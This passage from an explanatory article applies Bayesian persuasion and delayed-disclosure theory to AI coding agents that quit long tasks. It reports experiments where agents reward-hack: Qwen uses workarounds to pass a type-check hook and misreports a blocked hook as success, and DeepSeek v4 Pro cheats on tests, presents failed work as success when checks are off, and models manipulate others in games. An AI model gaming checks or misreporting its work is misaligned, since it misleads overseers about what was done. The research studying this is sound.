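# Telling AI agents how hard a task is: disclosure, effort and the agents' strategic response

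## An agent that quits early and a developer who knows more

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task over many steps. It reads files, runs commands, checks the results and decides what to do next, including when to stop. The developer who sets the task often knows more than the agent about how much work it needs or what finishing it will earn. Information design, a branch of economics, studies how one party can influence another's choices by deciding what the other learns. Economists developed the theory for rational people. A developer who applies it to AI agents hopes to keep them working on hard tasks by choosing what to reveal about those tasks and when.

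Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a program that crashes on large files. The agent sees an error message and a folder of source code. The developer knows from an earlier attempt by human engineers that the bug involves forty source files and that the repair will take several hundred steps. The agent edits one function, sees the error message change, and submits its patch at step thirty. If the developer had told the agent at the start how big the job was, it might have planned for the work, or it might have given up even sooner.

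### Why an agent stops early

*UltraHorizon* (2025), a benchmark of long exploration tasks, let language models choose when to submit their results, and some submitted too early while others waited too long. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) describes later coding agents that also act too early, editing code or submitting a patch before they have examined enough of the repository. Its remedy is a separate control program that checks the agent's command record for the required evidence before allowing an edit or submission.

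An agent may stop early for several reasons, and telling it more about the task affects only some of them. *Last Step Matters* (2026) points out that each further step costs money for computation and tool use. Operators therefore often cap the number of tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes and by which its use is usually billed. A cap ends the run whatever the agent expects. Training that favoured short answers may also leave an agent with a habit of finishing quickly, which a message about the task may do little to change. An agent may also stop because the work ahead looks too large for the reward, and in that case a message about the size of the job or the reward can change its decision.

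Agents also commonly work for too long. *Termination Lag* (2026) examines coding agents that keep working after they have a correct patch, running tests, reading files and sometimes editing the code again. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes "premature handoff" (stopping before gathering enough evidence or trying to recover from an error) from "over-persistence" (continuing after the evidence shows that the agent needs outside help). Some early stops are correct. In one case from that paper, the agent cannot read the test files, so it keeps its patch and reports that verification is incomplete. A developer should find out which fault an agent has before trying to make it work longer.

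### What effort and cost mean for a learned agent

Effort here means the work an agent puts into a task before it finishes or stops, measured in hours, steps, tokens or verified progress. Effort can have a "cost" for a learned agent (one whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules) even if the agent doesn't get tired. Its choices only need to trade off reward against work, because its training penalised length or because its instructions put a price on tokens.

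In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) propose to model an AI agent as maximising the user's payment minus the cost of doing the task. They concede that this partly conflates the agent with the company that provides it, and that how agents respond to incentives depends on their training. As preliminary evidence, they cite a decline in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two design changes, which let the model decide how long to think and set the default effort to a middle level. The episode is good evidence that a provider may economise on effort, but much weaker evidence that the model itself weighs cost against reward.

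Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, make the trade-off exact, with effort as a token budget. An agent that spends x tokens produces output of quality

q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where M is the highest quality the model can reach and k sets how fast it gets there. The agent receives a share α of the quality and pays c per token, so it maximises αq(x) − cx. The first token adds αMk to its reward. If α is at or below c/(Mk), that token costs at least as much as it brings in, and the agent spends nothing. Above that threshold the best budget is (1/k) ln(αMk/c), which grows with the share, but ever more slowly.

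Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, also have a "burn-in", the number of tokens they must generate before accuracy rises above zero. Sreenivas and Larson put it at about 1,000 tokens for two small DeepSeek models on a set of mathematics problems. Burn-in raises the share at which starting is worthwhile. The forty-file repair has a similar but longer burn-in, since hundreds of steps may pass before anything works.

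The agent in these formulas is an ideal maximiser. Sreenivas and Larson also showed three language models the results of the last twenty rounds and prompted them to choose the token budget for smaller models. All three chose budgets below the optimum, a result Sreenivas and Larson treat as preliminary. Setting a budget for another model's work also differs from abandoning one's own long job halfway.

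### Work the developer cannot command

Economists call the developer's problem moral hazard. One party bears the burden of the work, and another benefits from the result but cannot observe or dictate how hard the first works. The worker then does less than it would on its own project. A developer who runs a coding agent can count the tokens it uses, but cannot tell from the count whether the agent used them to find the fault or to reread the same file.

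The standard remedy for an agent that quits early is a contract that pays for results. In the model of Sreenivas and Larson, the delegating party raises α until the agent finds more tokens worth buying. A developer often cannot do this, because the reward comes from past training, an agreed price or a scoring rule that someone else controls. But the developer can still give the agent information. An agent that weighs reward against work has to rely on the work it expects, which depends on its belief, meaning the probability it gives to each possible size of the job. (For a learned agent, "belief" means the probability that best accounts for its choices.) A message that shifts this belief can change the agent's choice without changing the reward.

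*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) sets out the basic theory, in which the informed party can influence the other only through information and cannot pay it or change its payoffs. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019), a survey that extends the theory to many players, adds that when decisions unfold over time, information can also serve as a reward for past behaviour. Delayed disclosure uses information in this way, since the developer tells the agent the truth only after it has done a set amount of work.

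### A disclosure policy, worked through

A disclosure policy is a rule the developer sets in advance for what to tell the agent in each case and when. A small invented example shows how such a policy affects a rational agent.

A developer has a queue of repair jobs, and one in five is easy. The agent earns 10 points for finishing any job, but loses 5 points for the work on an easy job and 15 on a hard one. It decides once per job whether to take it and finish it or to decline. The developer wants every job done. If the agent can't tell which jobs are easy, it expects to lose 1/5 × 5 + 4/5 × 15 = 13 points for the work, more than the reward, so it declines everything. If the developer tells the agent whether each job is easy or hard before it starts (immediate disclosure), the agent takes the easy ones, 20 in every 100.

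Now let the developer say "looks easy" of every easy job and of one hard job in four, and "looks hard" of the rest. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the belief of an agent that knows the policy and hears "looks easy":

P(easy | "looks easy") = (1/5 × 1) / (1/5 × 1 + 4/5 × 1/4) = (1/5) / (2/5) = 1/2.

In a batch of 100 jobs, 20 easy ones and 20 hard ones carry the label. A labelled job is equally likely to be easy or hard, so the agent expects the work to use up 10 points, the same as the reward. The theory assumes that an indifferent agent does what the developer prefers, so the agent accepts all 40 labelled jobs, including the 20 hard ones it would have declined had it known they were hard.

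The developer cannot stretch the label further. Bergemann and Morris state the limit as an obedience condition: the agent follows a message only if no other action would serve it better, given what the message implies. If h is the share of hard jobs that carry the label, obedience requires

1/5 × (10 − 5) + 4/5 × h × (10 − 15) ≥ 0,

which holds only when h is at most 1/4. A developer who put the label on half of the hard jobs would lower the agent's belief to one third. The agent would then expect to lose by working, and would decline all 100.

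Kamenica and Gentzkow developed this one-shot theory. In their example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the full outcome to a judge. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 30 percent and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge convicts 30 percent of defendants if the investigation is fully revealing, but 60 percent if the prosecutor chooses the investigation that yields the most convictions, even though the judge knows its design and purpose.

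They also proved that the only restriction Bayes' rule places on the beliefs a policy can produce is that their average must equal the starting belief. In the repair queue the agent believes "easy" with probability 1/2 in 40 percent of cases and with probability 0 in the other 60 percent, which averages to the starting belief of 1/5. The best policy can then be read off a graph of the developer's payoff against the agent's belief, using the lowest concave curve (one that never bends upwards) that stays on or above the plotted payoff. The curve's height at the starting belief is the most that any policy can achieve. In the queue the payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at a belief of 1/2, so the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 1/2. Its height at 1/5 is 2/5, which corresponds to the 40 jobs in 100.

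The gain comes from the jump, because if the payoff is already concave in the agent's belief, no policy does better than silence. In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, Alonso and Câmara describe a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work harder on a policy of uncertain value. The bureaucrat's effort rises with the value he expects, but at a falling rate. If both start from the same beliefs, no experiment the politician could run would raise the bureaucrat's effort on average, because good news adds less effort than bad news removes. Sreenivas and Larson's token formula is flat at first and then concave, which implies that news about an uncertain reward could raise the average effort of an agent near the threshold but would lower that of an agent far above it.

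The developer's influence also depends on what the agent can find out alone. Bergemann and Morris give the receiver, here the agent, a private clue about the true state. In their example, a clue that is right 60 percent of the time is too weak to alter the receiver's decision. As the clue gets more accurate, the designer, here the developer, can bring about fewer outcomes, and has no influence over a fully informed receiver. A coding agent that can search the repository and count the affected files has this kind of clue.

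### Why the developer has to be bound by the policy

When a hard job comes up, the developer would gain by calling it "looks easy", whatever the policy prescribes. An agent that expects this learns nothing from the label, stays at its starting belief of 1/5 and declines. The policy therefore works only under commitment, meaning that the developer is bound to follow it even when breaking it would be to the developer's advantage. *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (2021) treats the power to commit as the core difference between persuasion and other models of communication, such as cheap talk, in which the informed party may send any message without penalty. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender with commitment does at least as well as under any of those other models, so their results give an upper bound for a developer who lacks it.

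They argue that the assumption often fits, as when a school adopts a coarse grading scale or a drug company registers a trial before enrolling anyone. A developer might come close to this commitment by writing the rule into the software that sends the agent its messages. The agent also has to know the rule. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) explicitly assumes a receiver who is aware of the policy, rational and Bayesian. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (2026) separates two ways the ideal can fail: the receiver may be unable to see the policy, or nothing may force the sender to follow it. A learned agent can face both problems at once, since it sees its own prompt but usually cannot check what the developer wrote about other jobs.

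### Withholding, delaying and lying

A developer who knows that the repair runs through forty files can withhold the number, delay giving it until step two hundred, or lie and tell the agent that there are four. The economic models differ in which of these they allow. Kamenica and Gentzkow let the sender choose how informative the evidence will be, but the sender must then report it truthfully. In some earlier models that they discuss, the sender must tell the truth but may leave part of it out; in others, the sender may lie but incurs a penalty. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) contrasts persuasion with another tradition, reflexive games, in which the informed party may give the other a false picture of the situation.

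Whether the label "looks easy" is honest depends on how the agent reads it. In the theory, the policy determines what a message means, so an agent that knows the policy reads the label as "even odds", which is true. A learned agent that has never seen the policy will probably take the words in their ordinary sense and be misled on 20 of the 40 jobs with that label. The developer can avoid this by calling those jobs "group A" and stating that half of them are easy, which is true whether or not the agent knows the policy.

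If a developer always announces easy jobs and never mentions hard ones, an anticipating agent, one that knows or infers this policy, will conclude from silence that the job is hard. An agent that considers only what it is told will not draw that conclusion.

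## Measuring how effort responds to stated difficulty and reward

In the invented repair queue, the developer already knew which jobs were easy, and the agent responded to the labels exactly as calculated. With a real agent, the developer must estimate how hard each job is and then check whether the agent's effort changes when it learns about the difficulty or the scoring, because no disclosure policy will help if its effort stays the same.

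### Estimating difficulty without running the agent

The most direct way to measure a task's difficulty is to run agents on it or time people doing it. This is slow and expensive for long tasks, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) tested a cheaper method that uses only the description of a task and its setting. The study collected results from 17 benchmarks, covering coding, mathematics, web navigation and other fields, with 5,230 tasks and 497 agents.

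They first turned the agents' successes and failures into a difficulty score for each task, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β, and sets

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is one unit higher succeeds 73 percent of the time. Krsteski and Meyer then trained a predictor to estimate a task's difficulty, β, relative to other tasks in the same benchmark. Its inputs included the length of the task description and a language model's short reasoning about the task. The most useful single type of input was other models' uncertainty about each next token of that reasoning.

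The predictions were modestly better than guessing. When the predictor had trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks, the rank correlation between predicted and measured difficulty was 0.399, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. On a benchmark it had never seen, the correlation fell to 0.225. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the predictor puts about 64 of every 100 pairs of tasks in the right order on the familiar benchmarks and 58 on the new one, compared with 50 for guessing. But Krsteski and Meyer estimate that the method uses only 4 million tokens for 100 tasks, compared with 100 million for running each task ten times in full.

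A developer who builds such a predictor should check how well it orders tasks of the same kind. A common alternative is AUC, the probability that the predictor scores a successful attempt higher than a failed one. Krsteski and Meyer show that a predictor giving every task the same difficulty still reaches an AUC of 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often whatever the task.

In this method, difficulty means how likely agents are to fail at a task, not how much work it needs. A five-minute task with a faulty checker and an impossible task both get high scores. Krsteski and Meyer use large gaps between predicted and measured difficulty to find such cases. For the repair queue, their predictor could help sort jobs into a probably harder half and a probably easier half, but it could not support a claim that a job needs several hundred steps. Sometimes an ordinary tool can count the work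 directly. A type checker, for example, lists every place where a program uses data in a way that conflicts with its declared type.

### What to count as effort

Token counts are the easiest measure of effort to collect, but they can miss improvements in the work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven language models to write essays and other short pieces, with and without an added exhortation to perform well. In blind comparisons, a panel of language models preferred the essay written with the exhortation in 84 percent of the cases that had a winner. Those essays were only 17 words longer on average, but a separate model found that they had deeper arguments and more coherent endings.

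In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. The models' answers correlated with a judge's ratings of effort at 0.31 to 0.44, but with response length in tokens at only 0.18 to 0.30. Both correlations are moderate, and the judge was a language model that may have rated responses higher for an enthusiastic tone.

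Token counts also don't fully explain which tasks models avoid. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) found that models avoided the longer version of a tedious task more often than the longer version of a creative one, even at the same output length. They used output tokens as the best available measure of effort, but acknowledged that exertion in a model, if it exists at all, may be more complicated.

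For a long job, a better measure is verified progress, the part of the work that a program outside the agent's control confirms is complete. One example is the number of errors that have disappeared from the type checker's list. A developer should also record the step at which the agent stopped and whether the agent or a cap ended the run.

### More errors, earlier exits

A 2026 experiment measured effort in this way while varying the size of a job. The researchers gave Qwen-3-Coder-30B, a coding model from Alibaba, a small Python package and command-line access. The model had to add a marker file and write a pre-commit hook, a script that runs automatically before a change enters the project's record and can block it. The hook had to run the type checker on all the code, and the change had to pass. They also prompted the model to fix any type errors that came up.

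The package already contained errors, so a hook that worked as intended blocked the change until the model repaired them. The researchers set the number of errors at 10, 51 or 258 and ran the model 100 times at each level. In each run, the model could honestly repair the errors, use a workaround to get the change past the check, or quit without recording any change.

| Type errors | Runs that quit, of 100 | Quits with no repair edits | Median steps before quitting |
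|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 1 (2%) | 56 |
| 51 | 64 | 50 (78%) | 20 |
| 258 | 76 | 71 (93%) | 17 |

Nearly every run that quit at 10 errors had tried to repair something, while nearly every run that quit at 258 had not tried at all. Honest repairs fell from 15 in 100 runs at the lowest level to none at the two higher levels. Workarounds did not rise steadily with the number of errors, numbering 25, 33 and 22 from the lowest level to the highest. But with 100 runs at each level, the researchers could detect only changes of about 19 percentage points or more.

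Most of the change came between 10 and 51 errors. Going from 51 to 258 errors made the job five times larger but shortened the median run before a quit by only three steps. There were also 12 more quits, a difference that could be due to chance. These results fit better with an agent that stops trying once a job looks large enough than with one that scales its effort to the work.

The researchers describe the quitting as a reflex. The model ran the type checker and saw the full list of errors, but never worked out how long the repair would take. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because the model writes out no reasoning before it acts. Some runs also suggest a simpler explanation: the model may have misunderstood what counted as finishing, rather than being put off by the size of the job. In one run, the hook blocked the change because of the 258 errors, and the model reported that as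 proof that the hook worked.

The experiment shows how one learned agent responded to difficulty that it discovered without being told by a developer. The agent saw the real error count when it ran the checker. The count and the work rose together, so the results cannot separate the effect of seeing a large number from that of facing a large job. The researchers also did not vary when the agent learned the count, which is what delayed disclosure would change. Each run was limited to 100 steps, which the researchers considered too few to repair 258 errors, but the runs in which the agent quit ended long before that limit.

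A reasoning model may respond differently. The researchers who first built this environment ran DeepSeek v4 Pro, which reasons before acting, on a version with 258 errors and a slightly different prompt. It left errors unfixed in 69 of 100 runs.

### The same job under two grading notices

In the next test of the Qwen experiment, the researchers kept the job fixed, using the package with 258 errors, and varied a short notice about grading in the prompt. One version described all-or-nothing grading, with full credit for a change that passed the hook cleanly and none for partial repairs. The other described a score equal to the share of type errors fixed, even if no change went through. The notice was only text, so the model received no credit in either case.

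When a notice described all-or-nothing grading, 1 run in 100 began a repair that the type checker confirmed, compared with 41 in 100 when the notice offered partial credit and 2 in 100 with no notice. The increase therefore came from the offer of partial credit, since mentioning grading alone had no visible effect. Workarounds appeared in 12 runs in 100 under each notice. None of the partial-credit runs finished the job, and 18 ran out of steps in the middle of a repair.

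An agent that weighs reward against work would respond in the same way. Under all-or-nothing grading, the agent earns nothing until it finishes all 258 repairs, so it has no reason to start if it thinks the whole job is too long. Under partial credit, each repair earns 1/258 of the score. The agent will start if that share is worth the effort of a single repair, even though it would never take on the full job for the full reward. All-or-nothing grading resembles the burn-in of the reasoning models described earlier, because both require a long stretch of work before any return.

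The notice may also have worked by explaining the task. In one all-or-nothing run, the model concluded that the existing errors were not part of the requirements. The partial-credit notice defined the score as the number of type errors fixed, which could have corrected that mistake even if the model did not care about credit. Testing a notice that emphasised the errors just as strongly but offered no credit would separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the credit.

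What the model wrote does not settle the question. It mentioned grading in 7 of the partial-credit runs and in 19 of the all-or-nothing runs, where it did less work. In separate tests, DeepSeek v4 Pro often wrote that it wanted to pass just before it decided to cheat. When researchers replaced those sentences and let the model continue, the rate of cheating fell by only about 5 percentage points, and the uncertainty range included zero. A developer should therefore measure an agent's response by what it does rather than what it writes.

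Even a verified score can overstate progress. One partial-credit run scored 0.996 because the type checker listed only one error at the end. That was a syntax error in a file the model had rewritten. This kind of type checker stops at a syntax error, so many other errors may have gone unreported. A better score would count an error as fixed only if the type checker could still check the whole program.

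### Beliefs about credit and checking

The experiments on DeepSeek v4 Pro give further evidence that a learned agent can respond to how its work will be scored. In one, the model had to write a short function, but one of the six tests was wrong, so no honest solution could pass them all. The model cheated more often when the score was pass or fail than when each passed test earned partial credit. The amount of partial credit made no difference, which suggests that the model distinguished between earning something and earning nothing.

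In this test, partial credit reduced cheating, whereas in the Qwen experiment it increased repair work but did not change the number of workarounds. The two tests used different tasks as well as different models. An honest solution would have earned DeepSeek five sixths of the credit almost at once, while Qwen faced hundreds of repairs.

DeepSeek v4 Pro also responded to information about how its work would be checked. It used fewer workarounds when a notice said that a reviewer would inspect its hook, though the drop was smaller when the reviewer was a simple pattern-matching script than when it was a senior engineer. In another test, the model had to make a web dashboard load faster while an automatic check was switched off. The test started from a point where the model was about to present failed work as a success. A message that the check was back on stopped this behaviour, while a control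 message that it was still off had little effect. This shows that the model responded to the change in the check's status, not just to a reminder that the check existed.

The instructions for the dashboard job also told the model that the target was achievable and that missing it probably meant it had taken a wrong approach. This is a disclosure about difficulty, but the researchers included it in all of these comparisons, so they give no estimate of its effect.

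### Discouragement, exhortation and promised rewards

Nahum and colleagues added a statement about difficulty to otherwise unchanged tasks. They tested ten short prefixes on five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. One prefix stated that the task was "likely too difficult for you", that effort would make no real difference and that there was no point in trying hard. With this prefix, judged effort, performance and response length all fell. When the models could choose between two tasks, they strongly avoided the one with this prefix.

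The prefix describes the task as difficult and effort as useless, and it comes close to telling the model not to try. A model that simply follows instructions would respond to that last part even if it ignored the stated difficulty. A developer who truthfully tells an agent that a repair involves forty files is only telling it that the task is difficult. Each task also required just a single written response, so the models never had to decide whether to continue a long job.

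Encouraging prefixes, such as one promising a $1,000 reward, raised the models' stated motivation but had mixed effects on their work. Describing money as something the model could lose helped most consistently, increasing effort and performance in all but one model.

Zhou and Ackerman tested promised rewards more strictly. They first inferred each model's preferences by having it choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries or different government policies. They then told the model that a sponsor would fund one of these outcomes if its writing won a competition. Writing done for a preferred outcome beat writing done for a less preferred one in 51.2 percent of decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of seven models and four kinds of writing showed a clear gain.

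The same models wrote better when the prompt asked them to. Responses to the direct exhortation won 76.8 percent of comparisons, with a clear gain in 25 of the 28 combinations. Responses to prompts that called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2 percent. The judges could therefore notice better work, so the null result for promised outcomes can't be due to an inability to do so. A reward might still affect persistence, but a short essay gives a model little opportunity to quit.

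Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, found a similar divide when they studied how often six models manipulated others in games and office tasks. Changing the incentive had a large effect when it altered the game's scoring, for example by subtracting points for a false claim, but little effect when the prompt only restated a goal the model already had. On their standardised scale, the average effect was 0.250 and 0.181 in the two settings where the scoring actually changed, and between 0.010 and 0.079 in the other four. They conclude that stating an incentive in a prompt is not enough to make a model act on it.

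The Qwen results seem to contradict this, because the partial-credit notice worked even though it was only text. But that notice also introduced a new scoring rule, which gave credit for unfinished repairs. The all-or-nothing notice restated what the task already required and had no effect. The sponsor's promise in Zhou and Ackerman's test also left the job's requirements unchanged. Wording about reward may affect a learned agent mainly when it changes which actions count as success, which would explain these results. This is a guess based on three very different measures (repairs begun, writing quality and manipulation), so a developer should test it on the agent in question.

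It is also unclear whether these models calculate what a reward is worth. In the bargaining game of Zaman and colleagues, five reasoning models almost stopped lying once the penalty made lying unprofitable. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model in the group that does not reason before answering, barely changed. Qwen-3-Coder does not reason first either, but it responded strongly to the grading notice, which it may have treated as a revised instruction.

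Wang and colleagues offered 20 models a choice between a task and a version twice as long, with no promised reward, and required each model to carry out its choice. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. The models generally chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. This gap grew with the models' general capability, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine models that always reason. Among the nine tested without reasoning, the correlation was 0.58 and not statistically significant.

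When Wang and colleagues gave models free time with a set of tools, the more capable models used more turns and made more tool calls than weaker ones, so they did not avoid work in general. Telling a model how long a job is may therefore have a different effect when the job is a dull repair than when it is an interesting one. However, the experiments measure which job a model picks, and a model that would choose the shorter job may still finish the longer one once it starts.

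### Why "hard" can raise or lower effort

In the Qwen experiment and in the test of the discouraging prefix, effort fell as the task looked harder. In theory, effort could also rise, because a harder task needs more work to reach the same result. The token formula from the previous section produces both effects for an ideal maximiser. A harder task has a lower k (slower gains in quality). As k falls, the best budget, (1/k) ln(αMk/c), grows until αMk/c falls to e (about 2.72), then shrinks, reaching zero when αMk/c is 1.

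Suppose the reward for the highest possible quality equals the cost of 10,000 tokens, so that αM/c is 10,000. We can then express difficulty as the number of tokens the agent needs to reach half that quality.

| Tokens needed for half the top quality | Best budget in tokens |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 610 |
| 1,000 | about 2,790 |
| 2,500 | about 3,680 |
| 5,000 | about 2,360 |
| 7,000 | 0 |

The effect of telling an agent that a job is "hard" depends on what the agent believed before and on how close its new belief is to the point where the job is no longer worth doing. An agent that expects a job of size 1,000 and learns that it is 2,500 will put in about a third more effort, but one that expects 2,500 and learns that it is 7,000 will not start, even though "hard" could describe the news in both cases.

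Izgarshev and Lukyanov (2025), in *Diagnostic Feedback under Hidden Task Difficulty*, reach a similar conclusion about rational people who don't know their own ability. In their model, effort helps most when a person is close to the standard for success. On an easy task, a high-ability person will probably succeed anyway, so extra effort matters more for a low-ability person. On a difficult task, extra effort matters more for the high-ability person, who is close to the standard, because the low-ability person will probably fail even after working hard.

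Whether calling a task difficult encourages effort can depend on how many people have high ability. Suppose effort raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points for someone whose ability is close to the task's standard and by 10 points for anyone else, and people work only if they expect a gain of more than 30 points. High-ability people are close to the standard on a difficult task, and low-ability people are close to it on an easy one. If 80 percent of people have high ability and no one knows their own, the expected gain from effort is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42 points on a difficult task and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18 points on an easy one. People will therefore work if told that the task is difficult, but not if told that it is easy. If only 20 percent have high ability, the expected gains are reversed, and people will work only if told that the task is easy.

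The effect of feedback about ability can reverse in the same way. Learning that they have high ability makes people work if they know the task is difficult, but relax if they know it is easy. Izgarshev and Lukyanov connect this to field and laboratory studies of people, in which the effect of feedback on later effort often varies and sometimes changes sign.

In their model, announcing difficulty alone has no effect, for the same reason that the labels in the repair queue had to be backed by commitment.

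The model suggests that hearing a job is difficult may make a strong learned agent work harder and a weaker one quit, but this prediction needs testing. The effect could even reverse when a developer replaces an agent with its successor. The Qwen experiment tested only one AI model, which finished few of even the smallest jobs, so it probably shows only the case where stated difficulty discourages effort.

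### Measuring a particular agent

A developer can measure how its own agent responds to stated difficulty by keeping one job fixed and changing only the message. Some runs would receive no information about the size of the job, and others would receive the true size at the start. Giving false sizes would let the developer test more values, but the agent may notice the mismatch once it looks at the code. The job's size should also be something the agent can't easily find out alone. A bug that runs through forty files is a better choice than a list of type errors, because the agent discovers the bug's extent only gradually, while a single command reveals the total number of errors.

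The comparison needs a control message of similar length that mentions the job but gives no new information about it, like the message that the dashboard check was still off. Each message also needs several wordings. Zaman and colleagues used one wording per condition. When they tried three paraphrases in two of their six settings, the measured effects of the instructions stayed within 20 percent of those with the original wording. The discouraging prefix shows how easily a statement about difficulty can become an instruction to stop trying.

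Detecting a small effect requires many runs, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the effect's size. If 100 runs per condition can detect a change of 19 percentage points, detecting a change of 10 points takes about 360 per condition.

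## Deciding when to reveal that a task is hard

In the Qwen experiment, the agent learned the size of the job as soon as it ran the type checker, and it usually gave up soon afterwards if the list of errors was long. A developer who controlled that information could hold it back until the agent had done part of the work. *Moving the goalposts* (Ely and Szydlowski, 2020) works out which disclosure policy gets the most work from the agent in this situation.

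Their theorem is about a forward-looking agent that works only when it expects the reward to be worth the remaining effort. It does not show whether a learned agent behaves the same way.

### The model

The agent has one task, whose difficulty is the number of hours of work it needs. In the simplest version, the task is either easy or hard. The developer knows which, but the agent knows only the base rate, the share of tasks that are easy. Each hour of work lowers the agent's payoff, and it can stop at any time. It earns the reward only if it has worked long enough before stopping. It can't see whether it has done enough, so it relies on the developer to tell it.

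The developer cannot change the reward or the cost of effort. The model assumes that the developer keeps to its disclosure plan, although it would later be tempted to wait longer before revealing that the task is hard.

Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong (2024), in *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping*, treat this model as one case of a general theory about persuading someone to stop at the right time. In their version, an agent that finishes the task and stops at time s receives

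e^(−rs)R − c(1 − e^(−rs)),

where R is the reward, c sets the cost of effort, and r is the agent's discount rate, which measures how quickly a future payoff loses value. If the agent stops too soon, it gets no reward and bears only the cost. The developer receives 1 − e^(−ρs), where ρ is its own discount rate. This payoff grows with every hour the agent works, whether or not the agent finishes the task.

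Ely and Szydlowski found that the best policy needs disclosures on no more than two dates. Before work begins, the developer says whatever makes the agent most likely to start, which for a pessimistic agent means giving it enough hope that the task is easy. When an easy task would be complete, the developer says whatever makes the agent most likely to finish a hard one. An agent with a hard task therefore learns the truth only after it has done enough work to be willing to finish, even though it would have refused the task if it had known at the outset.

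### A job of 4 hours or 12

An invented example shows why this works. A developer has a queue of repair jobs, half of which are easy and take 4 hours each, while the rest are hard and take 12. The agent earns 10 points for finishing any job, loses 1 point for each hour of work, and does not discount the future. It can stop partway through a job, unlike the agent in the earlier repair queue, which had to finish any job it accepted.

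Under immediate disclosure, the agent does the easy jobs, because each brings 10 − 4 = 6 points. It declines the hard ones, which would bring 10 − 12 = −2. It works an average of ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2 hours per job.

If the agent is told nothing, it cannot tell at hour 4 whether it has finished. Stopping there completes the job half the time, so the agent expects ½ × 10 − 4 = 1 point. Working 12 hours guarantees the reward but nets 10 − 12 = −2 points, and declining the job nets 0. The agent therefore works 4 hours on every job. The average time worked per job doubles to 4 hours, but the extra time goes into hard jobs that the agent abandons a third of the way through.

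Now suppose the developer says nothing at the start and reveals at hour 4 whether the job is easy or hard. If the job is easy, the agent stops and collects its reward. If the job is hard, 8 hours remain and the reward is still 10, so the agent carries on because finishing leaves it 2 points better off than stopping. The average time worked rises to ½ × 4 + ½ × 12 = 8 hours.

An agent that knows this policy is still willing to start, because it expects ½ × 6 + ½ × (−2) = 2 points. This is better than declining or getting 1 point by ignoring the developer and always stopping at hour 4.

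| Policy, half the jobs easy | Average hours per job | Jobs finished, of 100 | Agent's average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate disclosure | 2 | 50 | 3 |
| Silence | 4 | 50 | 1 |
| Truth at hour 4 | 8 | 100 | 2 |

The policy works because the agent cannot recover the first 4 hours by stopping. A hard job takes 12 hours and earns 10 points, but at hour 4 only 8 hours of work remain for the same 10 points. The agent continues only because less work is left, and it would do the same if someone else had put in the first 4 hours. It is therefore not committing the sunk cost fallacy, in which people continue because of what they have already spent.

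The promise of the truth also makes the agent readier to start. Under silence, it begins only if at least 40 percent of jobs are easy, since it needs 10 × p to cover 4 hours of work, where p is the share of easy jobs. If it will learn the truth at hour 4, it begins whenever

p × 6 + (1 − p) × (−2) ≥ 0,

which holds when p is at least 1/4. Koh and colleagues describe future information of this kind as a carrot that gives the agent a reason to keep going. The threshold of 1/4 also has a simple meaning. Under this policy the agent finishes every job it starts, so each job earns 10 points, and it breaks even when the jobs take 10 hours on average. A mix of one easy job to three hard ones has exactly that average.

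### Which hours are safe

Telling the agent whether a job is hard at any time from hour 2 to hour 4 produces the same average of 8 hours. After 2 hours, a hard job has 10 hours left, and the agent is barely willing to finish it for 10 points. If it learns any earlier that the job is hard, it quits. If it isn't told until after hour 4, it spends time on easy jobs that it has already completed. A time near hour 4 leaves more room for error about what the agent is willing to do.

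The developer can also inform the agent gradually. Koh and colleagues describe a policy in which the developer reveals at random moments that an easy task is easy, so an agent that has heard nothing grows steadily more pessimistic. In their example, this policy leads to the same amount of work as a single announcement and relies less on commitment.

When half the jobs are easy, the developer needs only the base rate and a check at hour 4 that shows whether the job is finished. It does not need to know in advance which jobs are easy, which helps because the predictors of difficulty described earlier order tasks only a little better than chance. If the agent can run a reliable check itself, it can infer from a failure at hour 4 that the job is hard, and the developer does not have to say anything. However, the agent must not discover the size of the job during the first 2 hours, and a coding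 agent that can search the repository might.

The argument also assumes that early work counts towards the hard version of the job. A coding agent that expects a small bug may spend 4 hours on a quick patch, then have to throw it away when it learns that the fault affects forty files. With 12 hours of work still ahead, it would quit. A developer could reduce this risk by first giving the agent the steps that both versions need, such as reproducing the crash and writing a test for it.

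It is less clear whether a learned agent becomes more willing to finish as the remaining work shrinks. Many of the Qwen runs with only ten type errors quit after trying for a long time to fix them, so the effort already spent did not keep them going. But some may have made little progress, in which case a rational agent would have had no more reason to continue than at the start.

### When most jobs are hard

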